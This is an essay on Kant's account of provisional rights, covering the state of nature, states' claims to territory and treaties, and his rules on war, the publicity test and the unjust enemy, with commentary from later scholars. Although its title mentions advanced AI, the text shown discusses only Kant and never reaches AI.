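# Kant on provisional rights between states, and what it implies when one state or company makes the rules for advanced AI

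## Why Kant thinks rights need a public authority

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher, argued that people can fully hold rights against one another only where a public authority makes, applies and enforces law for all of them. Without such an authority, their claims to land, goods and promised services are provisional. They may keep and defend what they have for now, but nobody has settled their claims in a way that binds everyone else. Kant applied this reasoning to states, which have no authority above them, and readers have argued ever since about whether he did so consistently. Most of what he wrote about states depends on his account of individuals, so the individual case comes first.

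Four of Kant's works matter here. The essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) identifies the slow spread of lawful government, within and between states, as the direction of human history. *Theory and Practice*, part 2 (1793), sets out the principles of a civil state in opposition to Thomas Hobbes. *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) is written in the form of a treaty, with articles for states to adopt. The fullest statement is the *Doctrine of Right* (titled *The Science of Right* in an old English translation), published on its own in February 1797 and then as the first half of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. It covers virtually every directly political topic Kant ever treated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*.

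### Freedom, right and the permission to coerce

In his political writings, Kant uses "freedom" to mean external freedom, which is independence from being constrained by another person's choice. He thinks it is the one right that everyone has by birth. It is narrower than free will and different from having plenty of options. For example, a man who stops travellers with a gun interferes with their external freedom, while a landslide that closes the road only takes away options.

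Everyone has this freedom equally, so each person's freedom is limited by the requirement that it can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. Right, for Kant, is the set of conditions under which one person's choices can coexist with everyone else's under such a law. It concerns outward conduct and mostly sets aside motives and results. When a merchant buys goods for his business, right depends on whether he and the seller dealt with each other freely, not on whether he profits.

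Kindness does not give a ruler authority either. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant describes a benevolent government that treats its subjects as children and decides how they ought to be happy. He calls this the greatest conceivable despotism.

Kant thinks the use of force to stop a wrong needs no further justification. A wrong, on his account, is an act that hinders somebody's freedom when that freedom could have coexisted with everyone else's. Force also hinders freedom, but force that stops a wrong hinders the hindrance, and so is consistent with equal freedom. Kant's example is a creditor, whose right to repayment means that she may have the debtor compelled to pay, not that she can make him feel he ought to.

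Anyone who says "this is mine" is therefore saying that force may be used on people who disagree, and those people can reasonably ask who gave the claimant that power.

### What a state of nature lacks

In a state of nature, parties who affect one another have no common lawgiver, judge or enforcer. They may still live peacefully, marry, raise children, trade and keep their promises. Kant describes this condition as empty of justice because nobody has the authority to decide disputes, not because people necessarily treat one another unjustly. In a rightful condition, public institutions determine by law what belongs to each person, apply that law to particular cases and enforce the outcome.

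Hobbes and John Locke had also argued that people should leave the state of nature, mainly because people are biased, frightened and badly informed. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Arthur Ripstein (2009) argues that Kant's case does not depend on these failings, and that the problems would arise even among people of perfect good will. The textual evidence is a little mixed. Kant remarks on the human inclination to play the master over others, and according to a student's lecture notes, he said that a civil state would be unnecessary if everyone had the same insight and the same good will. Ripstein does not take the lectures to be Kant's considered view, and the published text of 1797 supports him, since Kant insists there that the argument holds however well-disposed people may be.

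These well-disposed people would need a lawgiver, to begin with, because general principles leave a lot open. Kant thinks reason alone can establish that a person acquires an unowned thing by taking control of it and giving a sign that she means to keep it. If she is holding an apple, she clearly controls it. It is less clear whether a settler takes control of a valley by fencing it, farming part of it, or marking its corners. Ripstein observes that, for land in general, several conflicting answers would be workable. Somebody therefore has to pick one for everyone.

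Even with a complete set of rules, people would still need a judge, because no rule can contain instructions for applying itself to every case. Those instructions would need instructions too. In *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law* (2021), Daniel Koltonski borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Sinclair. The law gives one person the clamshells on the beach and another person the clamshells in the sea. Both accept the law, but they disagree about a shell that the waves are moving back and forth. Even if both judge honestly, neither has a duty to defer to the other's judgment.

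David Enoch has raised an objection that applies to this view. A person who takes the shell does so because, as she sees it, the shell is on the beach. It doesn't matter to her reasoning that she is the one who believes this, so she isn't claiming any special authority. Koltonski replies with an analogy to games. Suppose people play baseball without an umpire and responsibly disagree about whether a move was legal. If each player is entitled to go by his or her own ruling, the move has no single status in the game they share, and a player who carries on as though it were legal has in effect ruled for everybody. The reply is a good one if right resembles such a game, with rules that careful people can honestly read in different ways. Someone who expects careful people to come to agree on nearly all questions of justice will think the problem smaller than Kant did.

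The third thing missing is an enforcer, and people would need one even if they all knew who owned what. A woman who leaves her neighbour's goods alone, with no security that he will do the same for her, lets him treat her belongings as available for his purposes. Kant concludes that she is not obliged to leave his goods alone until she has a guarantee that he will leave hers alone. Ripstein takes the reason to be that nobody can rightfully be made to serve another person's purposes one-sidedly. On this reading, Kant's argument resembles Hobbes's point that it is foolish to keep your side of a bargain first, but it concerns what people can demand of one another. The woman has no duty to assume that her neighbour has a good character, so his having one doesn't solve the problem. Public enforcement solves it by letting her get her goods back if somebody takes them.

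Kant concludes from these gaps that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have a duty to leave the state of nature, and that each may force the others to leave it too. Capps and Rivers, in *The Postulate of Public Right* (2024), describe this as a perfect duty that people owe to each other. This conclusion causes most of the trouble once Kant turns to states.

Kant also wants the public powers separated. He calls a ruler who both makes and enforces the laws a despot, even if the ruler means well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is because such a ruler in essence makes a private will into the public will.

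### Why one party's will cannot bind the rest

Ripstein uses the example of someone who catches a wild fox. While she is holding it, other people already have to leave it alone, because they can't grab it without laying hands on her. If she owns the fox, everyone must leave it alone even after she has shut it in a pen and gone home, including people who have never heard of her. They had no such obligation before she caught the fox, so she has supposedly created it by herself.

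Kant argues that a unilateral will, meaning the choice of one party or of any group that leaves out some of the people affected, cannot make law for others. An agreement between two people is still unilateral in relation to a third. Even if everyone else in the world told one man to give up a piece of land, theirs would still be a unilateral will, with no more right to contest his claim than he has to assert it.

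The American philosopher John Simmons thinks Kantians make too much of unilateral imposition, because people impose things on each other all the time. Someone buys a rare stamp that others were saving for, or leads a group of children down a trail that other walkers use for solitude. Players occupy a public tennis court, and everyone else has to keep off it.

Ripstein treats these cases differently. The stamp's buyer disappoints other collectors but gives them no new duty, since they already had to leave the stamp alone when it belonged to someone else. The walkers lose their quiet but acquire no new duty either. The tennis players do seem to impose a duty on others, but only because a public authority made the court public and set rules for using it. That is why they may play a match there but not build a house. Patents work the same way. An inventor can forbid others to copy her design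 by registering it at the patent office, but not by registering it with a friend, who has no more power over strangers than she does.

The distinction in this exchange is between changing other people's circumstances and putting them under new obligations. Anyone may change others' circumstances within the limits of their existing rights, and the results can be very unwelcome without wronging anybody. Putting people under a new obligation requires everyone's authority, even if the obligation is light or leaves them better off. Ripstein notes that on Kant's view nobody may force others into an arrangement merely because they would benefit from it.

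Kant calls the authority of everyone together an omnilateral will. It is the united will of all who are to be bound, expressed through public institutions. Under a public law of acquisition, the person who catches the fox still acts alone, but she uses a power that the law gives everyone on the same terms. The law need not rest on an actual vote or historical contract. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant asks the lawmaker to consider whether a whole people could possibly agree to it. A law that creates a hereditary ruling class fails that test, and so does a war levy that taxes some landowners but exempts others of the same class.

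This requirement is weaker than it may sound. Kant allowed that a single person could represent the people, although he preferred elected representatives, and he denied the vote to women and to anyone who depended on an employer for a living. He still distinguishes rule by a few officials from the unilateral will he rejects, because officials act on behalf of everyone they govern, under a law that creates and limits their office, whereas the fox-catcher without a law acts only for herself. The difference is real, though it will seem slight to people who had no say.

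Commentators disagree about where this problem fits in Kant's argument. Ripstein treats unilateral acquisition as a separate defect, alongside the lack of assurance and the lack of a judge, while Koltonski sees unilateralism as the basic problem with acting on one's own judgment of right at all.

### Provisional and conclusive right

Kant thinks people can have provisional rights to things even before there is law, so not everything is free for the taking. A person may claim and defend a provisional right for now, but it does not yet bind others fully because no public authority has settled it. A right is conclusive once public law has settled and secured it, so that it binds everyone under that law. Kant describes provisional possession as possession in expectation of, and preparation for, a civil condition. The holder may resist people who would push him off his land while refusing to enter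 such a condition with him.

Scholars disagree about how much a provisional right amounts to. In *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, Rafeeq Hasan (2018) distinguishes three readings. On the weak reading, people in a state of nature already have rightful claims and lack only security for them. If so, as Vujeva explains in *Kant on Provisional Property Rights and the Idea of General Will*, a new state must simply confirm whatever people had properly acquired before it existed. On the strong reading, merely making a property claim in a state of nature wrongs other people. Hasan defends a middle reading, on which people wrong nobody by making such claims, but make them in anticipation of a condition in which no single party decides who may make them. This reading best fits Kant's talk of expectation and preparation.

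Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025) argue in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature* that provisional ownership is logically impossible, so property cannot give anyone a duty to submit to a state. They add that public law conflicts with Kant's notion of freedom more than private law does, which leaves people with a duty, other things being equal, to stay in the state of nature. Kant himself wrote that if there were not even a provisional "mine and thine" before the state, there would be no duties about it either, and no obligation to leave the state of nature. On Hasan's reading, Kant could reply that a provisional claim can be one that someone holds on the condition that she is ready to put it before a common authority, rather than a weaker version of a full right.

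Unlike acquired rights, a person's right to her own body is hers from birth, so Ripstein denies that it is provisional. In his view, she may repel an attacker whether or not there is a state. But two people can each believe in good faith that the other is attacking, and without a judge there is no answer to who was right beyond what seems right to each.

Kant divides public right, the body of law that would end this condition, into three levels. The right of a state governs people who live under one government. International right governs relations between states, which he thinks are themselves in a state of nature. Cosmopolitan right governs relations between states and foreign individuals or peoples, and covers only the conditions of hospitality. He thinks people need all three because the earth is a globe, and on its finite surface they cannot scatter so widely that they never meet. Kant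 warns that a lack of law at any one level undermines the other two, and that the whole system must eventually collapse.

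## Which rights of states are provisional, and why

Kant considers nearly all rights of states provisional. States have no government above them, just as people in a state of nature have none, so he treats their claims as provisional in the same way as a settler's claim to a valley. He needs only a few paragraphs of the *Doctrine of Right* for this (§§53–54 and the opening of §61), because he relies mostly on his argument about individuals. Commentators have written far more about the case of states, partly because a state's hold on its territory may not be much like a settler's hold on land.

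### The analogy between states and individuals

Kant treats a state as a moral person, meaning that it can act, owe things and suffer wrongs in its own name, apart from whoever governs it. If a king signs a treaty and dies, his successor is still bound by it, because the obligation belongs to the state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant adds that a state is a society of people that no one but itself may command or dispose of. He therefore forbids rulers to acquire an existing state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.

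States live side by side without a common authority. When Kant was writing, no legislature could make law for both France and Prussia, no court could try a dispute between them, and nobody could enforce a verdict. States' claims therefore remain unsettled, as individuals' claims do without such institutions, even if every government is honest and peaceable.

Kant calls this a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting, because strength ultimately settles disputes between states. Two neighbours may trade peacefully for fifty years, but both governments know throughout that if they disagree about a harbour and neither gives way, the stronger one will get it.

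Kant thinks that states do one another no wrong by living in this condition, but that the condition itself is wrong in the highest degree. A state that relies on its own army and judgment breaks no law that it shares with its neighbour, because they share none. By staying in a condition where strength settles disputes, however, both states keep law out of their dealings altogether. Kant concludes that neighbouring states have a duty to leave the condition together.

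Kant says in §61 that what states hold is provisional until they leave the state of nature and enter a lawful condition. It could become conclusive only in a universal union of states, comparable to the union by which a people becomes a state.

Helga Varden, who writes on Kant's political thought, thinks the arguments for what she calls the "private rights" of states are parallel in structure to Kant's arguments about assurance and private property among individuals (*International and Cosmopolitan Political Obligations*, 2021). Kant points out a difference in §53. International right covers relations between whole states, but also relations between a person in one state and a person in another, and between that person and the other state. A quarrel over one farm or one ship's cargo can therefore become a quarrel between two states as moral persons.

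### What the word "provisional" covers

In §61, Kant says that all the right of nations is provisional, along with everything external that states can acquire or keep by war. This covers more than the spoils of war, because a state can use war to keep anything it is able to defend. A province that it has governed peacefully for three centuries is included, as is one that it seized last spring.

Territory is the main example of a provisional right of states. Kant says a right to take possession of land extends as far as the holder can defend it, and he applies the same rule to coasts. The sea within cannon range of the shore belongs to the coastal state, and outsiders may not fish or gather amber there. Beyond that range, the sea is open to everyone. The rule is workable, but it lets a state enlarge its waters by building cannons with a longer range, and other states have had no say. Such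 a claim is provisional because one party's power sets a limit that everyone else has to observe.

Treaties, by contrast, are provisional because no one has the authority to decide what they require when the parties read them differently. Neither party can complain that the other imposed the terms, since both agreed to them. States that never signed are in a worse position, because two governments cannot create obligations for a third by agreeing with each other.

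Gains from war are provisional even after a peace treaty, because the treaty stops the fighting without settling who was entitled to what. On Kant's account, the winner dictates terms by its power and may not base them on a claim that the loser was in the wrong, since no judge has ruled on that.

Citizens' property rights are also provisional against foreigners. Suppose a woman owns a field near a border, and a mining company in the next country digs under it. Her own courts will uphold her deed against any fellow citizen, but they have no authority over a company that stays on the other side. Her government can take up her case with the neighbouring government, but the two states' rights against each other are not settled, so her claim to the field isn't either.

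A people's right to unite into a commonwealth seems not to be provisional. Kant calls this right original and thinks that even a defeated people cannot lose it. They did not acquire it by taking possession of anything, so, unlike a border, it doesn't need anyone's confirmation.

### Property inside a state

The woman's field raises a harder problem, because Kant's claim is stronger than the example requires. In §15 he discusses how anyone could first come to own a piece of land, which he calls one of the most difficult problems to solve. He considers solving it through the original contract, the idea of an agreement by which a people forms a state. He adds, without limiting the point to disputes with foreigners, that acquisition would still be provisional unless the contract extended to the whole human race (6:266, by volume and page of the standard German edition).

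The reasoning starts from Kant's view that all people originally possess the earth's surface in common. He means that everyone has to be somewhere, the surface is finite, and before anyone has acquired a part of it no one has a better claim than anyone else. He does not mean that people once held it as a company holds its assets. A person who acquires a field therefore excludes everybody else on earth from it, and only an omnilateral will can put them all under that obligation. Even the united will of a state's citizens leaves out most of the human race, so it is still unilateral toward outsiders. A national land registry is in the same position toward foreigners as the fox-catcher was toward her neighbours.

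Messina argues in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis* (2019) that in a world like ours, with inhabitants sufficiently like us, all acquired rights are necessarily provisional, including rights to property, territory and sovereignty. The standard view, by contrast, restricts provisional right to the state of nature and the passage out of it. Vujeva writes that Ellis and Yeomans also hold that property stays provisional in the civil condition, and that Yeomans connects Kant's view with the particular state of German society between about 1770 and 1830.

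Kant gives good reasons to doubt that anyone's rights are conclusive. He says in §61 that a universal union of states would be too large to govern, so if conclusive rights require such a union, nobody will ever have them. He also gives a reason that concerns only a state's internal law. In §52 he says that this law remains provisional until the state becomes a true republic, in which the people govern themselves through representatives, and few states of the 1790s were close to that.

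But the same section also contains the best evidence against Messina. Kant describes the true republic as the condition in which each citizen can be conclusively assigned what is his, without adding that the republic must first join with every other state. If Messina is right, Kant should not have written this, because even a perfect republic could not assign its citizens anything conclusively while its neighbours remained independent.

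A less helpful objection appeals to the heading of §15, where Kant says that people can acquire things conclusively only in a civil condition. Messina can accept this, because it makes a civil condition necessary for conclusive right without implying that it is sufficient.

The conflict between the passages is much smaller if a right can be conclusive toward some people and provisional toward others. The woman's title to her field is then conclusive toward her fellow citizens, who share a lawgiver and courts with her, and provisional toward the mining company. But Kant understands ownership as a right against every possible possessor, so a title that fully binds only some possessors is incomplete as ownership. On that point 6:266 is correct on Kant's terms, and Messina is right to take the passage seriously. Still, the relative reading explains what people gain by founding a state even if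 the rest of the world never joins them.

Vujeva suggests another way to soften the claim. He says rights can hold conclusively once there is a rightful condition among states, which implies achieving perpetual peace "or at least striving for it". If striving is enough, rights could become conclusive in a world that is only moving toward a universal union. This is attractive but hard to reconcile with the argument from 6:266, because people who are striving toward a common authority still don't have one.

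The thesis may matter less in practice than it seems to. Messina argues that its consequences are more modest than earlier readers supposed. It clearly gives no one permission to walk into the woman's field, and her fellow citizens are under a law that keeps them out.

### Whether a state owns its territory

Messina counts territory among the things that states acquire, but Ripstein (2019), in *Political Independence, Territorial Integrity and Private Law Analogies*, denies that it is property. Kant divides private right into three kinds: rights to things, rights to another person's performance, and rights of status, such as those of a parent over a child. Ripstein looks for a counterpart to each kind in the relations between states. Two states are like private persons in that neither is above the other, but he thinks the counterparts differ from private rights because each state is a public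 thing that exists for everyone under its laws.

On his classification, territory is more like a state's body than like its property. A person who loses her coat still exists and can buy another, but a state that lost all its territory would have nowhere to make and apply law. An invader therefore attacks the state itself, not merely something it owns. If this is right, one might expect a state's claim to its territory to resemble a person's right to her own body, which Ripstein does not regard as provisional.

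Kant's texts support both sides on whether a state owns its territory. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he calls the sovereign the supreme proprietor of the land. Although the title sounds like ownership, he derives from it a right to tax the private owners, and he says that the sovereign has no land of its own alongside theirs. This fits Ripstein's view. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, however, Kant says that a state is not a belonging, unlike the ground on which it sits, a contrast that makes sense only if the ground is a belonging.

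The comparison with bodies has its own limits. A state can sell territory and survive, as Russia did when it sold Alaska to the United States in 1867. It is also obvious where one person's body ends and another's begins, whereas neighbouring states tend to disagree about their borders. Ripstein's view can perhaps establish at most that a state has an unacquired right to some territory in which its people can live under law. The borders of that territory would still be provisional.

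Yitzhak Benbaji, who works on the ethics of war, thinks that Kant, as Ripstein reads him, misconstrues the standing of states toward the territories they rule. In *A Semi-Kantian Just War Theory*, Benbaji finds a deep tension between two claims. The first is that states are independent of each other because each has a duty to provide a legal order in the territory it rules. The second is that a state acts illegally whenever it uses non-defensive force in territory it does not actually rule. Conquest shows how the two could conflict. Suppose an invader takes a province and sets up decent courts there. The invader now provides the legal order, and the state it drove out no longer rules the province. It is unclear why the old government, if it was wronged, may not take the province back.

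Benbaji's own proposal, which he calls semi-Kantian, is that a state is fully legitimate only if all other states recognise its right to rule its territory. Such recognition is much closer than actual control to the omnilateral authorisation that Kant demands, and a conqueror would not gain full title while other states withheld it. But one spiteful neighbour could deny a well-governed state full legitimacy by refusing to recognise it. Universal recognition also wouldn't settle where an ambiguous border runs.

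Ripstein distinguishes treaties from contracts in a similar way. In Kant's account, a contract gives one person possession of another's choice, so that she may require him to do a particular thing, such as deliver a horse. He can give her this because his powers are his to use for his own purposes. But Kant says that whoever holds the power to make law can dispose of it only through the collective will of the people, and cannot dispose of that will itself. A government that promised to legislate as its neighbour directed would therefore be giving away something that does not belong to it.

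An objection to this is that states seem to acquire rights to each other's choices when they buy goods from one another and make agreements. If a government pays a neighbouring government in advance for ten years' supply of gas, it has bought a claim to what the other state will do. If the gas stops, its complaint is very like that of the buyer whose horse never came.

Ripstein could answer that many such purchases take place under some country's private law. A state that buys a building for its embassy usually buys it as anyone else in that city would. But this answer doesn't cover an agreement between two governments that no country's law governs. Such an agreement seems to give each government a right to what the other will do, so a treaty can contain something much like a contract. The objection doesn't affect the claim about territory, because a right to gas deliveries is not a right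 over land. It does mean that even if Ripstein is right about territory, states hold acquired rights against each other, and those rights are provisional in the ordinary way.

### A river that moves

Suppose an old treaty makes a river the border between a northern and a southern state. Over eighty years the river shifts south, and a strip of land with sixty farms ends up on the northern side. The northern government says the border follows the river. The southern government says the treaty divided the land, and the river was just a convenient way to mark the line. The treaty's negotiators didn't consider that the river might move.

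Kant's rules for rivers don't settle the case. He says that someone who holds both banks of a river can acquire the river, but here each state holds one bank. He also says that when a river's bed shifts in an owner's favour, the added land is the owner's without any further act. That rule favours the north, but it applies to landowners under private right. The southern government can reasonably deny that it governs the meaning of a treaty between states, and both governments may be reasoning honestly.

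If the north has been running the strip for some years, its provisional right permits it to continue, which includes policing the roads, taxing the farmers and hearing their lawsuits. It may also resist southern troops who come to take the land. The southern claim is just as unilateral as the northern one, but Kant gives an advantage to the party whose claim is compatible with setting up a common authority. Vujeva uses this passage against readers such as Ripstein, who grant that people have valid claims before there is a state but deny that anyone has the authority to enforce them. In his view, a provisional right already includes permission to use force to defend the thing claimed.

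The advantage depends on whether the northern government is ready to accept a common procedure for deciding the border. If the south proposes one and the north refuses, the north can no longer justify holding the strip by saying that it is waiting for law. If the south refuses, it gains nothing by pointing out that the northern title is provisional, because Kant says that a provisional acquisition has the full effect of a guaranteed one while others oppose entering a civil condition.

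The north may not treat its own reading of the treaty as law and punish the south for breaking it. It also may not use the strip as a reason to tell southern farmers what to grow on their side of the river. Kant says that neighbouring peoples may resist each other's attempts to impose a way of using land, as long as they stay within their own boundaries.

The farmers show how the two levels connect. A family that bought its farm under southern law still has a deed that every southern court accepts, but the northern land office has no duty to accept it merely because those courts do. The family still has title, but that title now depends on a question that nobody has the authority to answer.

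The two governments might agree to clear the strip and leave it empty. Kant says it would then belong to both in common, so a third state could not move in on the ground that nobody was using it. Or they might set up a joint court and accept its ruling, which would do a lot to settle the border between them. But a third state further downstream, which claims a share of the water, had no part in creating the court and would not be bound by it.

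### Why provisional does not mean void

Kant calls provisional acquisition real acquisition, unlike a void deed, which has no legal effect and which everyone may ignore. He even says that in a state of nature the will can rightfully oblige everyone to recognise a unilateral act of taking possession. This is hard to reconcile with his view that one party's will cannot bind others. Slenzok and Trzcionka think no reconciliation will work, because they consider provisional ownership logically impossible.

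Vujeva traces the force of a provisional claim to the idea of a united will of everyone, which in his view is already contained in the common possession of the earth, before there are any states. This idea makes it valid to claim a field, but only public law can award the field to anybody. In doing so, public law is still bound to some extent by what the earlier idea made valid. If the same holds between states, a future court for the two river states could move the border, but it could not treat the strip as if nobody had any claim to it.

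Kant's discussion of colonies shows that provisional rights still bind others. He describes Native Americans, the Khoikhoi of southern Africa and the inhabitants of New Holland, now Australia, as peoples who had not entered a civil condition, so by his own argument their rights to their land were provisional. If that made the rights void, European settlers could have taken the land without wronging anyone. Kant rejects the usual excuses for doing so, including the argument that whole regions would otherwise have stayed without civilised inhabitants, because they would let a good end justify any means. Where herders and hunters depend on wide stretches of land, he says, newcomers may settle only by contract, and may not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance to get one.

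## What a state may do while there is no common judge

A state whose rights are only provisional may still defend them, and Kant accepts that this sometimes means war. He says in §56 of the *Doctrine of Right* that war is the permitted way for a state to pursue what it believes is its right, for example when two governments disagree about a province and neither gives way.

Winning a war does not show that the winner was right. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant compares the outcome of a war to a so-called judgment of God, such as a trial by combat, in which the fight decided the legal case.

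Kant's rules for states that have no common judge are in §§55–60 of the *Doctrine of Right* and in the six Preliminary Articles of *Toward Perpetual Peace*. Most of them limit war, but in one passage he seems to let a state attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour has grown strong. Two years earlier, he had condemned what looks like the same thing.

### War without punishment

Kant holds in §57 that no state may fight a war to punish another, because punishment is something a superior does to a subject, and no state is another's superior. This broke with tradition. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, points out that Augustine and Aquinas thought a just war had to have a punitive aim, and that even Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, considered punitive war legitimate. Orend (1999), in *Kant's Just War Theory*, argues that Kant was a just war theorist,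 but Orend includes punishing the violator among the purposes of a just war, which Kant rules out.

The ban matters most when the fighting ends. The winner may not charge the loser for the cost of the war, because that would be declaring that the loser fought unjustly. Nor may it turn the country into a colony or enslave its people. Both sides must return their prisoners without ransom, even if one side holds far more than the other. Kant thinks the idea of peace itself includes an amnesty.

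Kant also forbids wars of extermination and subjugation. He remarks that a war of extermination could bring perpetual peace only in a graveyard for the whole human race. A state may fight to keep what is its own, but not to gain so much power that it threatens others.

Kant considers conduct during war the hardest part of international right, since it is difficult even to conceive of a law for a lawless condition. He answers that states must fight in ways that leave them able to make peace and enter a rightful condition later. This rules out assassins, poisoners, snipers who lie in wait for individuals, and agents who spread false news. If a government has poisoned its enemy's ministers, the survivors are unlikely to trust it to keep a treaty. An invading army may requisition grain from a province it holds, but it must give receipts so that the country can share out the burden after the war.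 It may not plunder the farmers, because it was their state that waged the war.

Three of the Preliminary Articles apply at once and in all circumstances. States may not sign a peace treaty with secret reservations, interfere by force in another state's constitution, or use the dishonourable methods just described. The other three, which concern standing armies, war debts and the acquisition of whole states by inheritance or purchase, allow some delay. A ruler who holds a wrongly acquired state may delay restoring its freedom if immediate restoration would harm that state, but he may not delay forever.

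Kant also argues that because citizens share in making the law, a government may not send them to fight unless they consent, through their representatives, to each separate declaration of war. He rejects an argument that a lawyer might make for the king: without the state's protection, a country would have far fewer sheep, chickens and people, so the people are largely the state's own product, and the king may use them up as a farmer uses up his potatoes. Kant suspects that monarchs dimly have something like this in mind.

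### Three grounds for war

In §56 Kant gives three grounds on which a state may go to war, the plainest being injury, when another state has actually attacked it or violated its rights. Reprisals also count as injuries if a people takes satisfaction for an offence without first seeking peaceful redress. Kant also wants wars to begin with a declaration, which he compares to an offer that the other side accepts, so that both have in a sense agreed to seek their rights by war.

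Kant holds that a state may also go to war when a neighbour is arming, without waiting to be attacked. He calls this a right of prevention. When Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony in 1756, he said he was forestalling an attack by Austria and its allies.

The remaining ground is another state's growth in power. A state may become so formidable by acquiring territory that its condition alone wrongs a weaker neighbour, before it has done anything to that neighbour. Kant says that in the state of nature the neighbour may then attack it, and he bases the balance of power on this right.

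This is hard to reconcile with Kant's account of individuals. On Ripstein's reading of that account, a collector who buys a stamp that others wanted does not wrong them. A kingdom that gains two duchies by a freely agreed union likewise seems not to wrong its neighbours, because although they are worse off, they have lost nothing that was theirs.

Kant's reasoning probably rests on assurance. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he says that a neighbour who lives outside any common law harms me even if he does nothing to me, because he deprives me of security. A strong state can exploit the lack of law in ways a weak one can't, so a state's growth makes the insecurity worse. But if the wrong is depriving others of assurance, the kingdom was already committing it before it acquired the duchies, and so were its neighbours. The kingdom's size explains why its neighbours are more frightened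 than before, but not why it alone has become a legitimate target.

### The publicity test

Kant discusses nearly the same case in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues there that any action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the principle behind it could not be made public. If I have to hide a plan because everybody would resist it, he reasons, they can only be resisting because the plan threatens everybody with injustice.

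Kant then asks whether smaller states may join together to attack a neighbour that has become formidable but has not yet harmed them. Suppose three republics adopt this policy toward the kingdom. If they announce it, the kingdom will attack first, probably before their armies have met, and it may defeat them one at a time by offering each a separate deal. Announcing the policy would bring about the attack they fear, so Kant concludes that the policy is unjust.

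Kant uses the same test to reject a large state's plan to annex a small state that divides its territory, since small states would unite against the large one if they knew of the plan. A few pages later he condemns politicians who destroy peaceful states on the claim that those states will become dominant.

Kant points out that his publicity test can show that a plan is unjust but not that it is just, because a state with overwhelming power can announce whatever it likes.

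A more serious weakness is that the verdict on the three republics depends on a prediction. If their combined armies were clearly stronger than the kingdom's, announcing the policy might persuade the kingdom not to take the duchies. The policy would then work because it was public. European governments sometimes defended the balance of power openly, and Britain and Spain named it as an aim of their 1713 treaty. Kant thinks such an alliance would be a feeble defence. In *Theory and Practice* he compares a peace based on the balance of power to a house in a story by Swift, so perfectly balanced that it fell when a sparrow landed on it. He may be right, but his argument is about how alliances behave, and it will not hold for every alliance.

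### Whether the two passages can be reconciled

Shell takes §56 seriously, and argues that Kant is less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than people usually think, and more alert to the possibility of political catastrophe. She quotes §42, where Kant says that nobody has to wait for actual hostility and that a person may use force against someone who already threatens him by his nature. This is good evidence that Kant did not think striking first was always wrong. But he says it while explaining why people may push each other into a civil condition, and crippling a neighbour because it has grown stronger does nothing to create such a condition.

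Orend reads the passage more narrowly. He takes Kant's "threats" to mean, presumably, a credible and imminent threat of invasion or attack. This would bring Kant close to modern law, which permits force only against an attack that is under way or imminent, as Rigstad (2015) explains in a review of *The Ethics of Preventive War*. The standard is named after the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Orend's reading fits an army massing at the border, but it can't cover the kingdom, because Kant says that a powerful neighbour's condition can be a wrong before the neighbour has acted, when nothing is imminent.

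Howard Williams thinks both of them concede too much. In his book *Kant and the End of War*, which Bernstein (2013) reviewed, he denies that Kant lets a state attack a hostile neighbour that threatens its rights but has not yet violated them. This reading fits the appendix and Kant's larger purpose, since states that keep attacking each other in advance are unlikely to form a peaceful union. But Kant uses the phrase "right of prevention" in §56 without suggesting that he is reporting someone else's opinion.

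Kant may have changed his mind between the appendix, which dates from 1795, and §56, from 1797. Orend finds the later work more sombre. But *Toward Perpetual Peace* already contains some support for acting early. Besides the footnote about lawless neighbours, it has an article on war debts, where Kant says that other states may combine against one that finances its foreign policy by borrowing, because its eventual bankruptcy will harm them.

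Kant's introduction to the publicity cases is more helpful. He says that the test resolves them only if the states have agreed to keep the peace among themselves. In §56, by contrast, he is describing states in a state of nature, and he repeats that phrase when he permits the attack. So he may have thought that the republics could strike the kingdom unless all the states had promised to keep the peace. This reading fits the wording of both passages better than the other proposals do, but it doesn't fit the reason Kant gives in the appendix, because a kingdom that learned of the plan would be just as likely to strike first if it had never promised anything.

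An act can also fall short of being right without wronging anyone. Kant thinks that parties in a state of nature do one another no wrong, so the republics might not wrong the kingdom by attacking it, even though their policy could have no place in a lawful order. But this proposal conflicts with Kant's description of the publicity test as a way to recognise what is unjust toward others, since those others include the kingdom.

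All of these readings leave some conflict, but only over the third ground. The appendix concerns a neighbour that has grown, so it gives no reason to doubt that a state may act against one that is preparing to attack. A government that cited §56 to justify attacking a neighbour for its size could claim at most that it had done the neighbour no wrong, because no peace agreement existed between them. It would still be helping to prolong a condition that Kant says both states have a duty to leave.

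### The unjust enemy

In §60, Kant defines an unjust enemy as a state whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim (the principle on which it acts) that would make peace impossible if every state adopted it. His example is the violation of public treaties. If all states broke their treaties whenever they found it useful, no war could properly end, because nobody could rely on the peace. He concludes that such a violation concerns every state, and that states may unite to take away the offender's power to repeat it. Size alone does not make a state an unjust enemy under this definition, and even a tiny state could be one.

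Disagreeing about what a treaty means is not enough. In the earlier river example, the northern and southern governments each think the other has misread the border treaty, but both accept that it binds them. A government that treats treaties as binding only while they suit it is in a different position. In practice the two can be very hard to tell apart, because a government that intends to break a treaty will normally claim to be interpreting it. Kant admits that every state in this condition is judge in its own cause.

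Kant also seems to have denied earlier that there could be an unjust enemy. Shell notes that in *Toward Perpetual Peace* he says no one can be declared one, since that would take a judge. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is about particular disputes. Without a judge, nobody can declare that the south is right about the river and the north is wrong. It is much easier to see that a state which rejects all treaties has rejected every way of settling such disputes except force.

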